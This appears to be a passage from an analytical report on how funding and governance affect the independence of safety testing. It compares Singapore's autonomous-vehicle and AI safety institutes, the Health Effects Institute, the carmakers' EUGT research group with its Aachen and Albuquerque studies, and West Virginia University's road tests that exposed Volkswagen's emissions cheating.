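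Wong (2026), in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, reported the same figures under a more flattering headline, although the January collision falls within those nine months. The headline could still be accurate if "accident-free" refers only to passenger rides, which it does not specify, because ComfortDelGro was still familiarising its vehicles with the roads without passengers at the time.

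The distance is also too short to support much of a conclusion. At the human crash rate that IIHS found in Waymo's American cities, 4.06 per million miles, drivers covering 189,300 km, or about 0.118 million miles, would have:

4.06 × 0.118 ≈ 0.48 crashes, and a chance of e^(−0.48) ≈ 62% of having none at all

Singapore's roads differ from San Francisco's, so this is only a rough guide. It does show that ordinary drivers would also be expected to have a clean record over this distance, and crashes with injuries are rarer still. The report's list of incidents is more useful, and it will become more informative as the fleet drives further.

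### The AI safety institute on the same campus

NTU's Digital Trust Centre opened in 2022 to research "trust technologies", such as methods of analysing data while keeping it private. CIO World Asia (2022) reported that S$50 million of its funding came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and the National Research Foundation, the state's research funder. On 22 May 2024 IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The grant began in October 2022 and covers all of the centre's work, so the amount spent on AI safety cannot be determined from it.

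Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* sets out how the two bodies share the work. IMDA is in overall charge, develops policy and deals with other governments, while the centre works with it on the technical side. Much of their testing asks how AI systems behave outside English, and they have done much of it with similar institutes abroad:

- With Japan's institute, they translated local safety tests into several languages.
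- With Canada's, they studied whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages.
- With Korea's, they tested whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks.
- With an international network of such institutes, they tested agents in several languages using Moonshot, their own open-source evaluation tool.

The institute mostly researches how to test. Companies must pass tests on CETRAN's circuit before their vehicles can go on the road, but the institute's published remit gives it no comparable authority, such as the power to make a company hand over a model or to hold back its release. Its researchers therefore have fewer opportunities to favour a company, but also less chance to stop one. Joint testing adds some protection, because a foreign partner knows the results and would notice if an unfavourable one were left out.

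### Company ties around the institute

The centre is publicly funded but also has ties to companies. Digital Trust Centre lists a joint NTU-Mastercard laboratory, launched in 2022, among its featured partners. The laboratory works on digital trust and cybersecurity. Mastercard is not one of the leading developers of general-purpose AI, so it has little obvious stake in how the institute tests chatbots. The tie would matter more if the centre assessed systems for proving people's identity online, because that is one of its research areas and is close to Mastercard's business.

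The government has closer ties to AI developers than NTU does. In June 2026, IMDA agreed a partnership with Microsoft on the safety of the most advanced AI (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). In October, Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI and pledged to hold technical exchanges on evaluating its models. The memorandum also covers capability building and "responsible adoption", and Anthropic announced it at the opening of its Singapore office (Koh, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026). An agency that cannot require a developer to provide a model has to get access by agreement. The difficulty is that the same memorandum covers both testing the company's products and encouraging people to use them.

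The institute and the centre do not include a conflict-of-interest policy in their descriptions of themselves. An ordinary university policy on outside interests would not resolve the centre's institutional conflict, because one of the centre's two public funders is also the agency that partners with Microsoft.

Some of the testing may eventually move to private firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that on the day of the Anthropic announcement, IMDA introduced a testing guide for AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. Accreditation did little to guarantee the independence of American guardrail laboratories, so the scheme's value will depend partly on whether it limits how much a firm may earn from the companies it tests.

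### What changes when the regulator is the client

Having LTA as the client removes the problems that did the most damage in Detroit and at Texas A&M. The company cannot choose an easier tester, decline the test, or withhold a poor result from the body that decides. It must also keep records and report incidents to LTA, which can order further tests, according to a summary of the 2017 rules by Legal Wires. LTA has also used its authority after the vehicles reached the road. In November 2026 it directed Grab, whose shuttles had covered the most distance that year, to pause some of its testing after a near miss with a schoolgirl, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026).

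LTA also has less reason than a manufacturer to favour any one vehicle, because it can authorise another company's shuttles if Grab's do badly. Its interest is in the technology as a whole. Singapore is short of land and drivers, and Khaw said in 2017 that these limits might help the country become "a global player in urban mobility solutions". In 2016, LTA's chief executive hoped to attract foreign developers to test, certify and deploy their vehicles there. A regulator with those ambitions might set the pass mark low for everyone, and comparing one company's results with another's would not reveal it.

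LTA's ambitions also give it a motive to be strict, because a serious crash could set back the programme it is promoting, and LTA would take much of the blame. That motive is strongest for dangers that would become public anyway. It gives LTA little reason to publish a list of failed tests or a disappointing score for a vehicle it plans to buy.

The arrangement does less to address the university's own interests. NTU's vice-president for research said in 2017 that the university was "primed to accelerate the development and deployment" of automated vehicles. CETRAN's early partners included BMW, Siemens and NXP, a chipmaker that supplies the car industry. None of this shows that a test went wrong, and realistic tests require engineers who know the industry. But having the government as a client leaves these ties in place and only adds a body that can overrule the university. For the Volvo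 bus, that body was also a partner in the project.

LTA could cheaply reduce the remaining doubts. It could publish the pass marks, the numbers of attempts and passes, and a rule that nobody who worked on a vehicle may help to test it. For a vehicle that NTU or LTA helped to develop, it could bring in an outside judge, as American officials did for the guardrail tests in San Antonio. LTA could include the pass marks and the numbers of attempts and passes in its next quarterly report, due by February 2027.

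## Three ways of paying for research on vehicle emissions

In Singapore, a regulator stands between the university and the companies whose vehicles it tests. Funders of research on vehicle exhaust have tried three other arrangements. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry share the cost of a research institute that neither runs. In Germany, three carmakers funded their own research association. In 2012, a research group that sells no cars hired West Virginia University, a public university, to measure what diesel cars emit on the road.

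### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. At first EPA and the companies distrusted each other, which led to "dueling, defensive science", according to Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. In 1980 the head of EPA and the companies' chief executives launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit organisation, as a source of evidence that both sides could trust. Dan Greenbaum was HEI's president when he gave this account.

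HEI gets half of its core funds from EPA and the rest from the vehicle industry. EPA granted it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018), which implies a core budget of roughly $10 million a year if the industry matched the grant. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 car and engine makers among the funders. If they paid equal shares, each provided about 2% of the core budget, so no single company could do much damage by withdrawing its funding.

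HEI's firewall works in steps:

1. The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee. The sponsors have no right to approve the members.
3. Every five years HEI writes a research plan, and the sponsors and other interested groups tell it which questions matter to them.
4. The research committee invites proposals, picks the winners in open competition and oversees the work.
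5. The researchers submit a full report of every analysis they carried out, and HEI can examine all the underlying data.
6. The review committee, which did not choose the study, assesses the report and writes a commentary on it.
7. HEI publishes the report and the commentary, whatever the study found.

The sponsors influence the institute only through the first and third steps. They have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies, so they have no official role after a result is obtained but before it is published. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, gave AI companies their private scores and let them decide which to release. The fifth step also guards against selective publication by the researchers, who can publish their best results in a journal but must give HEI the others too.

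HEI takes no policy positions. According to Greenbaum, the board feared that if it did, people would suspect that later results were meant to support those positions.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The best-known test of this arrangement concerned a study that HEI had not funded. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 people in six American cities and found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The finding supported limits on fine particles that would be expensive for power plants. The researchers kept the participants' health records confidential, and opponents attacked the work as "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts.

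EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to examine the Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger study by the American Cancer Society. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues reported the results in July 2000 in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*. They first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. Then they tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models.

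The team reproduced almost all of the Harvard numbers, including the 26%. It also found that the original researchers had left out some of the follow-up period. Restoring it added 928 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and 14 deaths, but made no important difference to the estimated risks.

All sides agreed on the referee before anyone knew the answer, and the referee saw the confidential data. Virginia and the Texas A&M institute never managed to arrange this in their dispute over the ET-Plus guardrail. The carmakers' money also did not prevent a result that helped the regulator, but this is less impressive because power companies had more to lose from the finding than carmakers did.

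### Weak points in the institute's design

The argument continued after the reanalysis. Enstrom (2018), supporting a proposed EPA rule on transparency in the science behind regulations, told the agency that his own reanalysis of the American Cancer Society data had found no robust link between fine particles and deaths. HEI's auditors could vouch for the confidential data but could not show it to everyone who doubted them.

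The sponsors also keep some influence. Because EPA and the companies must agree on board members, either side can presumably block a candidate. No committee has to follow the sponsors' advice on priorities, but that advice could steer research away from questions that would embarrass both EPA and the companies. A critic from industry might add that EPA also has a stake in HEI's results because it uses them to justify its own rules.

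The biggest risk to the Health Effects Institute (HEI) at present is financial. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) thanks government and industry for their "sustained support", and HEI has a research plan that runs to 2030. But the White House has asked for $4.2 billion for EPA in the 2027 fiscal year, less than half of the $8.8 billion Congress provided for 2026, according to Just Climate's *Highlights from FY 27 EPA Budget Proposal*. It is unclear how much such a cut would reduce HEI's funding. If EPA withdrew altogether, HEI would lose half of its core funds and its balance between government and industry money, because the vehicle industry would become its main funder.

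### The German carmakers' association

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW provided all the funding for the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials EUGT, from 2007 until it closed in 2017. The group's director, Michael Spallek, had been chief medical officer of Volkswagen's commercial vehicles division. The group did no research itself but hired scientists, according to The Irish Times' *10 monkeys and a rigged Beetle*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

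EUGT chose topics that suited companies selling diesel cars. It sponsored work that challenged the World Health Organization's 2012 decision to classify diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. It also paid for two studies that concluded that keeping older diesels out of city centres barely reduced pollution. Germany's Federal Environment Agency later criticised the studies' methods, but by then the studies had influenced policy. The OECD and Britain's health guidance body cited them, and in 2014 an Austrian court relied on this research when it ruled against residents of Graz who wanted limits on diesel traffic. The court called the study "thorough" and did not mention who had paid for it.

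Industry-friendly conclusions can be correct, and HEI has published some. An HEI study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that short-term local measures against traffic congestion had apparently done little to prevent problems such as premature births. The same team found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped. Readers have more reason to trust the first finding because HEI would have published the second anyway. EUGT offered no such assurance, although Daimler said that a committee of university scientists had reviewed all the group's research.

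### The volunteers at Aachen

EUGT paid €220,000 for an experiment at the university hospital of RWTH Aachen, a public university. The researchers wanted to know whether nitrogen dioxide, a gas found in diesel exhaust and welding fumes, affects healthy people at low concentrations.

Rudolf Jörres, a researcher in Munich, had devised the study in 2010 and 2011. It moved to Aachen in 2012 for technical reasons and lack of time, and the two teams applied to EUGT for the money. Brand and Kraus, in *Die biologische Wirkung von Stickstoffdioxid (NO2) bei Gesunden*, the funding proposal, planned for 25 healthy non-smokers to spend three hours in a test chamber on four days at least a week apart. The volunteers would breathe a different mixture each time, in random order:

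- filtered air, for comparison
- 0.1 parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen dioxide, a level relevant to outdoor air
- 0.5 ppm, the recommended workplace limit at the time
- 1.5 ppm, three times that limit

The volunteers did not know which mixture they were getting, but the examiners did. Before and after each session, the team measured lung function and looked for signs of inflammation in nasal samples, coughed-up mucus and exhaled breath.

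The highest dose served as a positive control, a condition expected to produce an effect and so show that the experiment can detect one. Brand and Kraus wrote that they could expect reactions with some certainty only above 1 ppm, and that the control was important for judging whether the measurements were adequate. The experiment took place in early 2014, and Brand, Bertram and colleagues published the results in 2016 in *Biological effects of inhaled nitrogen dioxide in healthy human subjects*. The hospital says the team found no statistically significant health effects, even at the highest dose, where the team had expected them.

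Healthy people may therefore tolerate the gas better than older studies suggested, or the experiment may have been unable to detect the effects. A rough calculation shows how large an effect it could have missed. In a study where each person serves as their own comparison, the smallest average change that researchers would detect four times out of five is:

(1.96 + 0.84) / √25 = 0.56 standard deviations

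The standard deviation measures how much the change varies from person to person. A smaller average change could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also reasonably excluded people with allergies or lung disease, because their reactions would be harder to interpret. Brand and Kraus had themselves noted that the evidence for increased airway sensitivity mainly concerned people with asthma. The study therefore provides little evidence about the city residents most likely to suffer from traffic fumes.

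### Aachen's defence

After the press connected the study with EUGT in January 2018, Uniklinik RWTH Aachen published a long reply, *FAQs on the NO2 Study*. It says that the hospital's institute accepts industry money only if the funder has no influence on the design or the work and no control over publication, and if the researchers disclose the funding. It says EUGT met all four conditions and only telephoned now and then to ask when the study would be finished. The university's ethics committee had approved the study unanimously in March 2013. DW's *German clinic defends auto firms' NO2 test ethics* (2018) reported that Thomas Kraus, who led the research, also denied any interference.

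The hospital stresses that the study concerned workplaces and had nothing to do with diesel. The result did not obviously favour industry. In 2016 Germany made the 0.5 ppm workplace limit legally binding, a tenth of the older 5 ppm limit, and the hospital says officials took the study into account. Exposing volunteers to pollution is also an established method, and HEI funded a study in which nearly 90 older adults breathed ozone.

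The German version of the hospital's defence, which the state's science ministry attached to its own report, misleadingly says the study tested concentrations below the limit. They were below the old 5 ppm limit, but the highest was three times the limit recommended at the time.

The hospital also argues that a conflict of interest would matter only if the client had influenced the work or made publication depend on the results. But the four conditions do not cover the choice of which proposals to fund, so they allow what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. EUGT could fund a study of healthy volunteers and reject one on people with asthma. The hospital acknowledges that EUGT was probably interested in whether effects occur at everyday concentrations.

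The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia saw no need to act. Its Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft told parliament in *Stickstoffoxid-Studie an der Uniklinik Aachen* (2018) that it had no doubts about the researchers' integrity. The ministry relied on the hospital's own account, much as Bavaria's ministry relied on what the university in Munich said about Facebook's contract. It welcomed the hospital's plan to look more closely at the interests of industrial funders.

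### The monkeys in Albuquerque

EUGT also commissioned an animal experiment from the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico, which had also worked for EPA. EUGT wanted to respond to the World Health Organization by showing that modern diesels were much cleaner than old ones. In 2014, ten macaques sat in airtight chambers for four hours, watching cartoons while they inhaled diluted exhaust. Lovelace compared a new Volkswagen Beetle with an old Ford diesel pickup.

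Volkswagen supplied the Beetle, and its engineers supervised the installation of the rollers on which the vehicles ran. The car contained illegal software that detected laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls, so it emitted only a fraction of the nitrogen dioxide it would have on the road. Jake McDonald, the scientist in charge, testified that he had not known about the software. "I feel like a chump," he said. Daimler and BMW said they had not known about it either.

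The experiment seems to have gone badly for its sponsors even though the Beetle was rigged, and nobody has explained why. DW's *Exhaust monkey test backfires on German carmakers* (2018) summarises a laboratory report, obtained by the newspaper Bild, that found more inflammation in the monkeys that breathed the Beetle's exhaust than in those that breathed the Ford's.

The contract tied full payment to a publishable paper. EUGT had paid $649,000 and withheld the last instalment of about $72,000, a tenth of the total price. Accounts differ on why no paper appeared. Bild reported that the findings were too damaging for the car industry, and quoted an unnamed person who had tried to tone them down in a rewrite. Lovelace said the study did not meet its standards for publication. In August 2016, almost a year after Volkswagen admitted using the software, Spallek was still urging Lovelace to finish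 the report, and he listed flaws in its methods without mentioning the software. McDonald said the decision to continue was the client's. Without the final report, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

### The apologies of 2018

The New York Times revealed the monkey experiment in late January 2018, and reports about the Aachen volunteers followed within days. Volkswagen apologised for "the misconduct and the lack of judgment of individuals", as Fortune (2018) reported, and suspended its chief lobbyist, Thomas Steg. Daimler suspended the employee who had represented it at EUGT. BMW removed its former representative from his duties but kept him on the staff. Steg returned to his post that June after an internal audit found no legal misconduct, and said he regretted not having done more to prevent the tests, according to DW.

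Many politicians and journalists treated the two studies as one scandal. DieselNet's *Volkswagen animal tests* (2018) argued that both were legitimate research by reputable institutions, and that nobody had shown that industry money had biased them. That is a fair defence of Aachen, which published its results and named its sponsor, but it is harder to accept for the Albuquerque experiment, in which a sponsor supplied a rigged car and the public never saw the report.

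### West Virginia University's road tests

The study that helped expose the software cost about a tenth of what EUGT had paid Lovelace. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which studies emissions from transport, had seen evidence that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more nitrogen oxides (a group of gases that includes nitrogen dioxide) on the road than in official tests. American limits were stricter, and ICCT hoped to show European lawmakers that carmakers could meet them. In late 2012 the university proposed a project with a budget of up to $193,662, and ICCT awarded the university about $69,387, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

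The team recruited three cars in southern California instead of relying on a manufacturer's sample, much as federal regulators do by buying cars from dealers. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) calls the three cars Vehicles A, B and C, and the 2016 slides identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team fitted each car with a portable instrument that measured its exhaust as it drove. The five routes covered motorways, hills and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Passat also drove nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

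California's air regulator tested the two Volkswagens at its own laboratory. The federal limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.044 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory result (grams per km) | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below 1, except about 10 on the hilly route |

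Because the Jetta emitted only half the limit in the laboratory, its emissions on the road were 30 to 70 times its laboratory result.

The gap was hard to blame on the test. The team had checked every car for fault codes and found none. It tested the portable instrument's accuracy by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the readings, because diesels usually emit more nitrogen oxides after a cold start. The BMW mostly met the limit, so the standard was achievable in ordinary driving.

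The results could still have had an innocent explanation. European researchers had already found diesels emitting four to seven times the limit on the road, and engineers knew that some pollution controls worked poorly at low speeds. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

The West Virginia University researchers presented the data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered the report in May. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device", and two weeks later EPA and California issued the first notice of violation. EPA said that the university's study had raised questions about the cars' emissions, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Volkswagen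 later pleaded guilty to federal charges and paid more than $26 billion in fines.

The university found the discrepancy but had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. It took a regulator to get the admission, which came 16 months after the final report.

### The same laboratory's other clients

West Virginia University's laboratory has never been independent of industry in general. It submitted *Heavy-Duty Vehicle Chassis Dynamometer Testing for Emissions Inventory, Air Quality Modeling* (2007) to sponsors that included the Engine Manufacturers Association as well as EPA and the California regulator. The university says in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that the laboratory provides design support as well as independent data. In 2016 Carder and colleagues called themselves "diesel guys" and argued that Volkswagen was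 the problem, not the diesel engine. If their background biased them, it was probably towards finding that diesels were clean, which makes their result more convincing.

Some of the laboratory's work has been less open. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, Fiat Chrysler said that tests of two of its diesel vehicles appeared to have been commissioned by a law firm that was suing it, and that the laboratory refused to discuss its report. Fiat Chrysler had an interest in discrediting the tests, and the refusal to discuss them does not make them wrong. But high readings would also have helped the law firm's case. The client is the most likely reason for the difference in openness, since the staff and the kind of test were much the same as in the ICCT study.

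### Which features made the difference

| Research | Who paid | Who chose the study | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEI's studies | EPA and the vehicle industry, about half each | An expert committee, without the sponsors | HEI must publish them |
| Aachen's volunteers | Carmakers, through EUGT | EUGT, from a proposal by the researchers | The researchers were free to publish them, and did |
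| Lovelace's monkeys | Carmakers, through EUGT | EUGT | Nobody published them |
| West Virginia's road tests | ICCT | ICCT chose the kinds of car, and the university proposed the method | The team presented them before delivering the report |

Guaranteed publication would have helped most in Albuquerque, where a finished report would have let outsiders judge the odd result for themselves. Aachen was already free to publish, but its study, which no independent body had selected, lost credibility anyway. If a committee like HEI's had picked the same proposal in competition, it would have been much harder to hold EUGT's money against the study.

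Mixed funding helps because each payer has a reason to watch the other. The carmakers and EPA each had an interest in making sure that HEI did not simply serve the other. EUGT's three main funders all sold diesel cars, so adding more diesel carmakers would not have provided that check.

ICCT had no product to protect, but it had hoped to show that diesels could be clean, and it was disappointed at first when two of the three cars failed badly. A funder without a financial stake can therefore still prefer a particular result. However, ICCT lost no sales because of the finding, and could even use it to argue for better road tests.

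Research under the West Virginia model is cheap and can start within months, but it depends on someone deciding to pay. Nobody was obliged to commission the 2014 study or to repeat it with other cars. HEI can plan research five years ahead, but only while both of its main sponsors keep paying.
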